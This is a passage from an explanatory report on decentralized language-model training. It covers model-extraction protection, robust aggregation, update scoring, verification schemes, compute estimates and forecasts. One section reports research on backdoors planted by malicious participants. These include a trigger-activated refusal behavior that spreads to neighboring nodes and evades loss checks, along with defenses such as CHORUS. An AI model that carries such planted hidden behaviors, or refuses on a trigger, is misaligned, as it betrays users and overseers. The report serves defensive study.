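Each INTELLECT-2 node downloaded the entire model. In a pipeline, each contributor needs only one stage, and Pluralis wants to prevent contributors from collecting the rest. Its researchers argue that people will supply expensive computing only if they can share in the model's income, which is difficult if any participant can take a copy.

A participant could collect all the stages of the model by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under a new name. If the participant ran one node and was placed at random in a seven-stage pipeline, this would take about 18 attempts on average. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent stages collected at different times from working together. At regular intervals, neighboring stages change their parameters in ways that cancel out, so the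 full model still works the same way.

Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 5 and the next multiplies by 7, giving 35 in all. The first stage doubles its number and the second halves its own, giving 10 and 3.5, and the product is still 35. Later they use a factor of 3 and get 30 and about 1.17. Someone who copied the first stage after the first change and the second stage after the second change has 10 and 1.17, with a product of only 11.7. Real stages use a large random matrix $T$ and its inverse in place of these factors:

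$$V_{\text{new}} = V\,T, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = T^{-1}\,U$$

Here $V$ is the last table of parameters in one stage and $U$ is the first in the next. The stages then delete $T$. A participant who saw one such change could match pieces from just before and just after it, so anyone rejoining has to wait until at least two changes have passed.

The researchers made 10,000 changes to existing models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and perplexity rose by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. They also trained small GPT-2 models with the changes, which took 1.6% longer than training without them and reached almost the same loss. These training tests used the Muon optimizer, while Pluralis-8B used AdamW.

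Long and colleagues tested an attack by assembling mismatched layers of a billion-parameter model and training it further to repair it. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took about 60% of the computing needed to get there from scratch, so an attacker with every piece would save some computing but still need a lot. An attacker could also feed the same text through the pipeline at two different times and use the activations to calculate the missing matrix. The researchers consider this second attack impractical and easy to block.

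All these tests simulated the network on a single machine. The scheme also assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a small share of the nodes. An attacker with a node in every stage at once could copy a matching set. Pluralis had its own nodes in every stage of Pluralis-8B, so in a run set up that way, the scheme could keep the model from contributors but not from the operator.

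## How can a run check work done by strangers?

A permissionless run accepts updates from machines that its organizers have never seen. Some machines will have faulty hardware or an out-of-date copy of the model. Some contributors will be free riders, who collect rewards without doing the training, perhaps by copying another participant's update or submitting the same update under several registrations. A few may try to spoil the model (poisoning) or plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Researchers call all of these participants "Byzantine", meaning that they may send anything, by accident or on purpose.

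An operator can screen nodes before they join. Agora's Authorizer can check each node's software, test its memory and connection speed, confirm that it can reach its peers, and make it prove its identity so that the operator can ban it later. But Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that once a node has joined, the operator cannot directly confirm that it is doing its work. The operator sees only what nodes report about themselves or publish to one another. Other methods test the work itself.

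### Averages that resist bad values

Suppose four honest nodes send the values 8, 10, 11 and 12 for the same parameter, and a faulty fifth node sends 500. The mean of all five is 108.2, while the honest nodes' mean is 10.25. The median, or middle value, is 11, and it would still be 11 if the faulty node sent five million. A faulty node that knows the other values can set the mean to any number it chooses. For example, it could make the mean −10 by sending −91. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one such node.

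Robust aggregation means combining updates in a way that limits the damage a few bad ones can do. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which picks the update with the closest neighbors. Suppose at most $f$ of the $n$ nodes are bad. In the slightly adapted version that *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyzes, each update $x_j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \sum_{i\in N_j} \lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2$$

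where $N_j$ contains the $n-f$ updates nearest to $x_j$, including itself. Krum uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. With $f=1$, the honest values 8, 10, 11 and 12 score 29, 9, 11 and 21, while 500 scores more than 700,000. Krum therefore chooses 10.

If fewer than half the nodes are bad, the chosen update $x^*$ satisfies

$$\lVert x^*-\bar{x}\rVert^2 \le 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)V$$

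where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the honest updates and $V$ is their average squared distance from it. In the example, the factor in front of $V$ is 8 and $V$ is about 2.19, so Krum's choice must lie within about 4.2 of the honest average. It is actually 0.25 away. With 49 bad nodes out of 100, the factor rises to 153 and the guarantee is much weaker.

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes one half as the upper limit on the share of dishonest nodes that any rule can tolerate. It also analyzes Multi-Krum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates and so wastes less honest work. In an open run, though, it is hard to be sure that most nodes are honest, because one person can register many. Steep hardware requirements help by making each extra node expensive.

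Krum's guarantee depends on $V$, so it weakens when honest participants have different data. Suppose four honest hospitals send the values 2, 3, 5 and 40, where the 40 comes from a hospital that treats mostly children, and an attacker sends 1. Krum and the median both give 3, but the honest average is 12.5. Both rules discount the children's hospital as an outlier, while the attacker's value passes as ordinary. The guarantee still holds, but it now allows an error of up to 45.

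Robust aggregation also works only when nodes produce comparable updates to be averaged. In a pipeline, each node passes its activations to the next stage, so a bad value can spread through the model before any averaging. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts trusted verifier programs between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of recent activations and gradients, and flags nodes whose results stray too far from it.

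In tests on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the strongest disturbances more than doubled the final loss without verifiers but barely changed it with them. The verifiers never detected several subtler kinds of tampering, but these raised the loss only from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. With 176 workers training a 4-billion-parameter model, the verifiers caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss ended at 3.71 instead of 3.67. All of these attacks tried to disrupt training, whereas an attacker who wants to plant a behavior in the model has no reason to raise the loss.

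### Gauntlet: paying for updates that help

Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which judges updates by their results. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how a validator applies a scaled-down version of a participant's pseudo-gradient $\Delta$ to the current model and measures the loss $L$ before and after:

$$\text{score} = L(\theta) - L(\theta-\beta\Delta)$$

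The validator measures both losses on the same randomly chosen training text, and $\beta$ sets how far the validator moves the model. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003. A negative score means the update made the model worse.

A free rider could pass this test with a copy of somebody else's good update. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant some text of its own to train on, and the validator calculates the score twice, once on the assigned text and once on random text. Training usually helps most on the text a model has just seen, so an honest update should do better on the assigned text. A copied update should help about equally on both. The validator keeps a running record $\mu$ of these comparisons:

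$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}(\text{score}_{\text{assigned}}-\text{score}_{\text{random}})$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how slowly old results fade, and the sign is 1 when the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 when it helped more on the random text. The record rises toward 1 for a participant that reliably trains on its assigned text and stays near zero for one that ignores it. In Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues gave a negative score to participants whose updates helped more on random text.

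Scores vary widely between rounds, even when a participant does nothing differently, but rankings within a round are more consistent. The validator therefore treats each round as a match between the participants it tests and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a system for rating players in multiplayer games. A participant's overall score is its rating multiplied by $\mu$.

The validator also runs quick checks on many more participants. It confirms that updates arrive on time and in the right format, and compares a few of each participant's parameters with its own to see whether the participant has fallen behind. In the original design, each failure cuts $\mu$ by a quarter, so five in a row cut it by 76%.

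A participant with a good record could still do serious damage with one very large update before its score fell. Covenant-72B's software reduced this risk by scaling updates relative to their median norm, or length, so that an update of length 100 would not dominate the average when the median was 2. Scaling does not change an update's direction, so a harmful update of normal size would still count as much as any other. The run also kept slightly more participants active than it needed, so that a spare could quickly replace anyone who dropped out.

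Lidin and colleagues first tried Gauntlet on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, which trained for 20,000 rounds. Each round combined the updates of the 15 top-scoring participants, but the validators had time to run the loss test on only five. With at least 15 people taking part, each would have faced that test at most once every three rounds on average. The model scored 51.0 on a test of common-sense reasoning, the same as a model trained conventionally for the same number of steps, and came within half a point of that model on two other benchmarks.

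This is good evidence that open participation doesn't have to ruin a model, but it doesn't show how well Gauntlet works against a determined attacker. In a separate simulation, Gauntlet correctly gave a higher rating to a participant that processed twice as much data and a lower rating to one that had fallen three steps behind, but neither was trying to deceive the validator. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring could miss malicious behavior.

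### Token rewards

Gauntlet pays participants in tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for AI work. It squares each participant's lead over the lowest score and divides the payment in proportion to the results. If three participants score 0, 1 and 3 points above the lowest, they get 0%, 10% and 90%. This encourages someone with ten GPUs to combine them into one strong participant instead of registering ten weak ones, so the validator has fewer updates to check.

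Rewards give people a reason to do useful work only if payment follows the quality of that work. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analyzed nearly two years of data from across the network and found that stake, the tokens a participant had committed, strongly predicted earnings, while measured performance had only a weak effect. The study covers many projects besides language-model training and predates the report on Covenant-72B, so it doesn't show how fairly that run paid. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes another Bittensor design, in which validators measure each node's work and pay in proportion to it, instead of giving the whole reward to the winner as an earlier version did.

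### Checking generated text with TOPLOC

Another approach is to check that a node did exactly the computation it agreed to do. Cryptographic proofs would be the strongest evidence, but they are far too slow. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) puts their overhead at 10,000 times the original computation or more. For a network with only 125 million parameters, proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes.

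Generated text is much easier to check than training. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that INTELLECT-2 used to check the text its community nodes generated for reinforcement learning. For every 32 tokens, a node records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer of activations, compressed into 258 bytes. A validator then runs the finished text through the model the node was supposed to use and compares the values. Generating text requires a separate pass through the model for each new token, but a validator can process all the tokens at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking can be up to 100 times as fast as generating.

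The values never match perfectly, because different GPUs round numbers differently. TOPLOC uses large values because they are less sensitive to these differences than small ones. The validator counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size, and rejects the text if more than 38 do. It also checks the finer digits of the values whose exponents match.

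| What differed from the agreed setup | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the software running the model | At most 28 |
| The node added instructions to the prompt | At least 67 |
| The node used a different model | At least 125 |

TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, even when the added instruction was just a short request to praise tacos. For a 13-billion-parameter model, making the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and checking took 81 milliseconds. A cryptographic method needed 986 seconds per token to produce a proof and 803 seconds to check it.

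TOPLOC doesn't catch every kind of cheating. Ong and colleagues say that slight changes to a model's parameters are much harder to detect, and that the method can't detect when a cheaper model generated the words and the agreed model only processed them afterwards. INTELLECT-2's validators ran separate checks on how the words were chosen. They could check only a random sample of the work, since an operator who doesn't know which answers they will check risks a penalty for cheating on any of them.

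### Checking training by doing it twice

Proof-of-learning is an older method for checking training. The trainer saves copies of the model during training, and a verifier reruns the parts where the parameters changed most. Arun and colleagues reject it because it has no rigorous guarantee and other researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on it. It also suits Gauntlet poorly, because Gauntlet lets participants depart from the standard recipe if their updates improve the model.

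Arun and colleagues' own method, Verde, gives the same training job to at least two providers. If their results differ, a referee finds the mistake without repeating the job. Suppose two providers disagree after 8,000 steps:

1. Each provider sends hashes of 20 saved copies of its model. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change.
2. The referee finds the first hash that differs, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
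3. The providers repeat those steps and send 20 new hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps. Another round narrows it to one.
4. The providers send hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
5. The referee checks the inputs and, if necessary, does that one operation itself to see who is wrong.

The providers repeat less than 6% of the job, and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model. The referee will accept the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, it will accept a wrong one, and there won't be a dispute if they all give the same wrong answer.

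Verde works only if honest providers get identical results down to the last digit. Ordinary GPUs don't guarantee this, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. Verde therefore comes with a software library, RepOps, that makes different GPUs do the calculations in the same order.

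RepOps made training a 1-billion-parameter model take 67% longer on an A100, a datacenter GPU, and 374% longer on an older T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. When two providers both run the training, the total GPU time on A100s is about 3.3 times that of ordinary training for the smaller model and 4.5 times for the larger one. A cryptographic proof would take much more computation, but RepOps guarantees identical results only when each provider uses a single GPU. It therefore can't yet check a run like Covenant-72B, in which every participant used at least eight GPUs.

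### A useful update can still be unlawful or unsafe

Gauntlet tests whether an update helped, while TOPLOC and Verde test whether a node did the agreed computation. Passing these tests doesn't show that the training data were lawful or that the finished model is safe. An update trained on pirated books could score well in Gauntlet, because the books may make the model better at predicting other text. A dangerous answer could pass TOPLOC if the agreed model wrote it.

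Verde comes closest to what a regulator might want, because providers commit to particular data and training steps. An inspector who had already approved the data could use Verde to confirm that the providers trained on that data. Gauntlet offers no such assurance, because participants can also train on text it didn't assign them.

Gauntlet doesn't measure training compute either. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that participants in the 1.2-billion-parameter run processed between 100 and 200 billion tokens. By the $6ND$ formula, that run used between $7.2\times10^{20}$ and $1.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP. If a run were close to a legal compute threshold, an uncertainty that large could make it unclear whether the law applied.

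### Can planted behavior survive the checks?

Average loss is a poor test for a backdoor because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) describes experiments in which a backdoor planted in a 1-billion-parameter model left validation loss almost unchanged. The backdoor still worked in about 60% of cases after further safety training.

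*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such behavior spreads from one participant to others. Sixteen nodes with dissimilar data fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, exchanging updates directly with their neighbors. One node planted a behavior that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger. Its neighbors never trained on the planted examples, but by the end their models refused an average of 48% to 63% of requests with the trigger, depending on the model and dataset.

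Loss on ordinary text did not reveal the attack. In one setting it was 1.236 with the attacker included and 1.239 with the attacker's updates removed, so a loss test like Gauntlet's would probably have missed the attack. The refusal rate also stayed near normal for about the first ten of the 24 rounds.

An existing detector, which flags updates that point in an unusual direction, missed up to a quarter of the attacker's updates and rejected more than a third of the honest ones. The team's own defense, CHORUS, tests how each update changes the model's behavior. Nodes that receive the same update try it on their own test prompts and pool the results. CHORUS reduced the refusal rate to at most 2.2% and rejected at most 4.7% of honest updates, but training took three to four times as long. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier defense that pools evidence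 in a similar way. Neighbors compare suspected triggers to separate real backdoors from false alarms that arise when nodes have different kinds of data.

CHORUS is promising, but it looks specifically for planted refusals. A different hidden behavior, such as a bias toward one company's products, would need different tests, which the defenders would have to think of first. The method also assumes that most of each node's neighbors are honest. The experiments used small add-ons (about 80 megabytes each) to existing models, so they don't show whether it would work when strangers train a whole model from scratch.

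## How large are decentralized runs, and could they reach the frontier?

The startup Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B on March 10, 2026. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), it was by a wide margin the largest decentralized pretraining run completed up to then. The run used about a thousandth of the training compute Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025.

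The table gives the main runs, with training compute from the $6ND$ formula.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | $6.0\times10^{22}$ | Up to 14 nodes at a time, with 112 H100s | Contributors on an approved list |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | Machines linked over the internet | Contributors on an approved list |
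| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | At least 70 over the run, with eight or more B200s each | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | $2.6\times10^{22}$ | 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | Anyone the Authorizer's checks let through |

Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a later run of roughly 100 billion parameters. If the model uses every parameter for every token, it would need about 800 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's training compute. CrowdGPT, from December 2026, is one of the small volunteer runs.

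The figure of 70 participants for Covenant-72B is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted registrations on the blockchain and call the result a lower bound, because a registration can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can hold several registrations, which would make the true number lower. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, attributes the run to about 20 participants, which is roughly how many took part at any one time. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of them.

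With eight B200s each, those 16.9 participants had about 135 chips. In each round, which lasted a little over 21 minutes, every participant took 30 steps, each on 192 texts of 2,048 tokens. That works out to a combined 157,000 tokens per second, or about $6.9\times10^{16}$ FLOP/s. At that rate, the run would take about 81 days.

Epoch AI gives a much higher speed for this network, an effective $9\times10^{17}$ FLOP/s, and concludes that it was about 300 times slower than the largest AI datacenters. At that speed, though, Covenant-72B would have taken six days to train. The figure is close to the peak speed of 200 B200s at 8-bit precision and may come from it. At the speed implied by the run's own settings, the network was more than 4,000 times slower than the largest datacenters.

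### How good are the models?

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against other decentralized models and some older models trained in ordinary datacenters. The tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing scores 25%; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage; and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

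| Model | Where it trained | FLOP | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | $6.0\times10^{22}$ | 32.7 | 70.3 | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Datacenter | $8.4\times10^{22}$ | 41.7 | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 31.1 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 56.8 |
| LLM360 K2 | Datacenter | $5.5\times10^{23}$ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 53.8 |
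| LLaMA-2-70B | Datacenter | $8.4\times10^{23}$ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 57.4 |

Covenant-72B used little more than half the training compute of LLaMA-2-70B. It scored higher on MMLU and on an easier set of science questions, but lower on the other five benchmarks. Compared with K2, which is closer in training compute, it scored higher on three benchmarks and lower on four.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in their data, tokenizers, training recipes and number of tokens. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, while Covenant-72B learned mostly from DCLM, a newer and carefully filtered collection of web text, and finished on 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions. Better data could have hidden a loss of quality caused by the decentralized method. Lidin and colleagues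 suspect that data and recipes explain most of the differences, whichever model scored higher. They report that in small experiments on identical data, their method did better than ordinary training on the benchmarks where Covenant-72B was strong. These experiments are more useful evidence than the comparison with LLaMA-2, but they only show results at small scale.

The other two internet runs did worse. LLaMA-2-7B beat both INTELLECT-1 and Consilience on all seven benchmarks, although Consilience had used more than three times as much training compute as LLaMA-2-7B. Consilience scored at chance level on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues tested a checkpoint from its first run and describe the project as ongoing, so these results may be a poor guide to the eventual model. They do show that a run's FLOP can predict its model's ability poorly. INTELLECT-1 compares better with models that used similar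 training compute. Epoch AI estimates that it was about as capable overall as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which used a similar amount at around the same time.

Covenant-72B is also far behind current models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, although OpenAI gave it five worked examples with each question and Lidin and colleagues gave Covenant-72B none. After further training for conversation, Covenant-72B solved 26.3% of MATH, a set of school competition problems. LLaMA-2-70B's chat version solved 10.7%, and today's leading models solve nearly all of them.

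Pluralis-8B had a better comparison because Pluralis also trained a centralized reference model. Avraham and colleagues report that the public run's final loss was close to the reference run's, even though nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. Both models had restricted activations, so this comparison tests only the effect of the unreliable network.

The run also processed tokens at 63% of the efficiency of a centralized H100 baseline, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations the pooled chips could theoretically have performed. The network processed 170,000 tokens per second, so its theoretical speed was about $4\times10^{16}$ FLOP/s, equal to about 41 H100s. At the baseline's efficiency, about 26 H100s could have matched the whole network, and those would fit in four ordinary eight-GPU servers. The run was therefore small, though a 37% loss of efficiency is tolerable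 for hardware that would otherwise sit idle.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier training had recently grown about fivefold a year, but was still about 1,000 times larger.

If decentralized runs grow by a factor of $g$ each year and frontier runs by a factor of 5, closing a 1,000-fold gap takes

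$$t = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln (g/5)}$$

years. With $g = 20$, this gives five years, close to Epoch AI's own figure of five and a half. The answer is very sensitive to $g$. A 600,000-fold increase spread over five full years is about 14 times a year, which would push the date back by more than a year and a half. With $g = 10$, catching up takes ten years.

Epoch AI doubts that the growth can continue, but it doesn't expect bandwidth to stop it. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit numbers and synchronized every 100 steps. Sending 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the values, the same connections could support training a model eight times as large. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute usually increase data in proportion to parameters, so a model eight times as large would take 64 times the training compute.

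Sending data while the chips are computing would allow still larger models. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then spent about seven synchronizing. Epoch AI estimates that doing both at once would double the possible model size. The gain is smaller than the ratio of 38 to 7 because a larger run would use more chips, which would finish each stretch of computing sooner and leave less time to send data.

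Together these changes would allow about 250 times INTELLECT-1's training compute, or $1.5\times10^{25}$ FLOP. Covenant-72B supports the first part of the argument. It was more than seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, yet it spent 70 seconds per round on communication, compared with 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1. But it used only eight times as much training compute, because it had 15 training tokens per parameter and INTELLECT-1 had 100.

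The harder question is how many chips such a project could gather, and Epoch AI uses two older networks as guides. Folding@home is a volunteer project in which people lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it reached $2.43\times10^{18}$ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined at the time. Running at that speed for 100 days would provide

$$2.43\times10^{18} \times 8.64\times10^{6} \approx 2\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP},$$

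similar to the training compute of GPT-4 and about 40 times that of Covenant-72B.

This comparison is generous because Folding@home's volunteers can run simulations separately and return their results late, whereas nodes training one model have to keep their copies in agreement. If training on 10,000 nodes takes six times the usual compute, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a language-model equivalent of Folding@home would match a datacenter run of about $3.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

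Bitcoin shows how much money a decentralized network can attract. Its machines perform about 943 billion billion hashes (the calculations that secure the network) per second. At $30 million for each billion billion hashes per second, the machines and their buildings are worth nearly $30 billion. The machines can't train language models, but the same money could buy a gigawatt-scale AI datacenter, which could train a model with $3\times10^{27}$ FLOP. To train such a model over the internet, a network would have to reward its contributors as generously as Bitcoin has.

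From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that their current growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at the current rate of 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. Growing 50-fold in three years or 5,000-fold in six would mean a rate of about fourfold a year, which is slower than the frontier's.

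The correction strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion that decentralized training is unlikely to catch up this decade. If the 20-fold trend continued, decentralized runs would reach even the Bitcoin limit in late 2028. By then, a frontier growing fivefold a year would be at about $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP, roughly 16 times that limit.

### Has the trend held in 2026?

Growth since the forecast has been much slower, at least among runs whose size can be calculated. Prime Intellect published its report on INTELLECT-1 in December 2024, and Covenant AI announced Covenant-72B 15 months later. Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a run of about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP by then, but Covenant-72B used a fifth of that. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which works out to growth of about 5.3 times a year. The frontier is growing at almost the same rate, so the gap would hardly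 close at this pace.

The comparison looks worse when 2026 is measured against the largest runs of 2025, which Epoch AI put between $6\times10^{22}$ and $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP. Covenant-72B falls inside that range. Even starting from Consilience's $2.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP, a run would need about $6\times10^{24}$ FLOP by the end of 2026 to keep to the trend. Orion-100B would have to train on about 10 trillion tokens to reach that.

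Two runs are weak evidence of a new trend. Decentralized projects are few, and a single well-funded one could suddenly multiply the record. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz described plans for a trillion-parameter run on the network that had trained Covenant-72B. At Covenant-72B's training speed, a trillion-parameter model would take three years to train on the same 1.1 trillion tokens if it used every parameter for every token.

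The frontier side of the comparison is uncertain too, because the 1,000-fold gap depends on an outside estimate of Grok 4's training compute. A developer with a more efficient method could also lead the field with less compute, which would narrow the gap.

Marin 535B-A23B, an open model from a project that began at Stanford, is a better-documented comparison. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that it finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. With 23 billion active parameters, the run used about $2.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes the hardware as 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, which hold 72 GPUs each.

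Marin started in mid-August, so it took about as long as Covenant-72B. Each of its 792 chips did roughly as much arithmetic per second as each chip behind Covenant-72B's accepted updates, so Marin was larger mainly because it had nearly six times as many chips. An open research project could gather that many chips in one place more easily than a token-paying network could across the internet.

### What would it take to go further?

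Enough chips exist for a frontier-scale decentralized run. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest datacenters each held less than 2% of them. Many of the rest probably stand idle for long periods, but their owners need a reason to contribute them. Lidin and colleagues had trouble filling even 20 places in the Covenant-72B run. Partway through, they had to extend the training schedule by 13,500 steps because fewer participants had joined than they needed.

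Covenant-72B's run cost an estimated $2.4 million, which is cheap by industry standards. The estimate uses Macrocosmos's figure of about $50 an hour for eight B200s, applied to each of the 24.4 participants active on average over 81 days. About 30% of the total paid for participants whose updates the validator didn't use. At the same cost per operation, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $2.5 billion, not counting any efficiency lost by using more nodes. A few companies can raise that much, but a network that pays in its own tokens could do so only if buyers valued the tokens at billions of dollars.

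When every participant has to hold the whole model, only those with enough memory can take part. Macrocosmos calls Covenant-72B permissionless "in the protocol sense but emphatically not in the participation sense", because hardly anyone can afford the machines. Macrocosmos was promoting a rival run, but its objection is sound.

Memory becomes a more serious constraint at frontier scale. A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. With $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, that gives a model of 2 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training one copy takes 33 terabytes of memory, or more than 400 H100s. Only organizations with their own clusters could join such a run, unless participants split the model between them as Pluralis-8B's did. The price of memory would then also affect how many people could take part, because volunteers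 contribute machines they bought for themselves, and fewer people own a card with enough memory when it is expensive.

The same run would need about 41 trillion tokens, 37 times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on. The survey *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) predicts that by 2028 there will be too little public data for training. The shortage would affect centralized developers too, and a decentralized run could have an advantage if it used private data from many holders. But Gauntlet works only if the validator also has the training text, so a network of strangers training on private data would need another way to check the work.

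Each extra node also reduces efficiency, which favors a few large participants over many small ones. However, a network of 20 datacenters would be less like what supporters of decentralized training had in mind.

Some of the field's choices suggest that these obstacles matter. Prime Intellect organized the training of INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 over the internet, then trained their larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster. The Decentralization Research Center, which is sympathetic to alternatives, interviewed 36 people for *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026). The report found working alternatives in most areas of AI, with the exceptions of chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training.

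### One company, many sites

A company that trains across its own datacenters avoids most of these problems because it already has the chips and the money, and can lay its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines an extreme case, a training run that draws 10 gigawatts, which is more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce.

The study places datacenters next to 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and links them with 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. Together the datacenters hold about 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% of their peak speed, these GPUs would perform $5\times10^{28}$ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4 and 100,000 times that of Covenant-72B.

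The sites would exchange full gradients after every step, as machines in one datacenter do, so the model would avoid the loss of quality that DiLoCo can cause. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Training it in 100 days would allow 4.8 seconds for each batch. To add no more than 5% to the training time, the sites would have to synchronize in about a quarter of a second.

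Signal travel takes up little of that time. Light travels through fiber at about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so crossing the whole network takes 24 milliseconds. Sending the gradients takes most of the rest. At 16 bits per number, they come to about $1.2\times10^{15}$ bits, which a connection of 6 petabits per second would carry in 0.19 seconds. That connection would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 100 million times the upload speed of a typical American home.

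Such a connection would add less than 1% to the cost of the datacenters and GPU servers. The study estimates that laying the fiber would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with about $90 billion for building the datacenters and another $150 billion for the GPU servers. The estimate is rough, and the particular gas plants may not be available, but the network would still be a small part of the total if the fiber cost many times more.

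Companies have disclosed less ambitious versions. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". According to Epoch AI, Google split the training batches for Gemini 2.5 between several nearby buildings. Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two datacenters 1,000 kilometers apart.

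*Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported that OpenAI was planning to train across several datacenters because power, permits and construction times made a single site too restrictive. OpenAI later trained GPT-4.5 that way. Microsoft is planning a network of large datacenters in different regions for the same purpose.

In November 2026, Core Automation trained across sites 9,000 miles apart, about three times the length of Epoch AI's imagined network. A signal takes at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far, which would still fit within the quarter of a second in Epoch AI's plan and would hardly slow a run that synchronized only every few minutes. Getting enough bandwidth is the greater difficulty, since an ocean cable costs more than fiber along a highway and usually has many other users.

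Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get the power. Long links can fail, each site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. But requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the American grid take over 55 months, and utilities are wary of building for a single large customer that might go bankrupt. For runs above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to split the work among sites drawing between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts each. Even the smallest of these sites would use more than a thousand times as much power as the chips that trained Covenant-72B.

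## What does oversight of training compute rely on, and what does dispersed training weaken?

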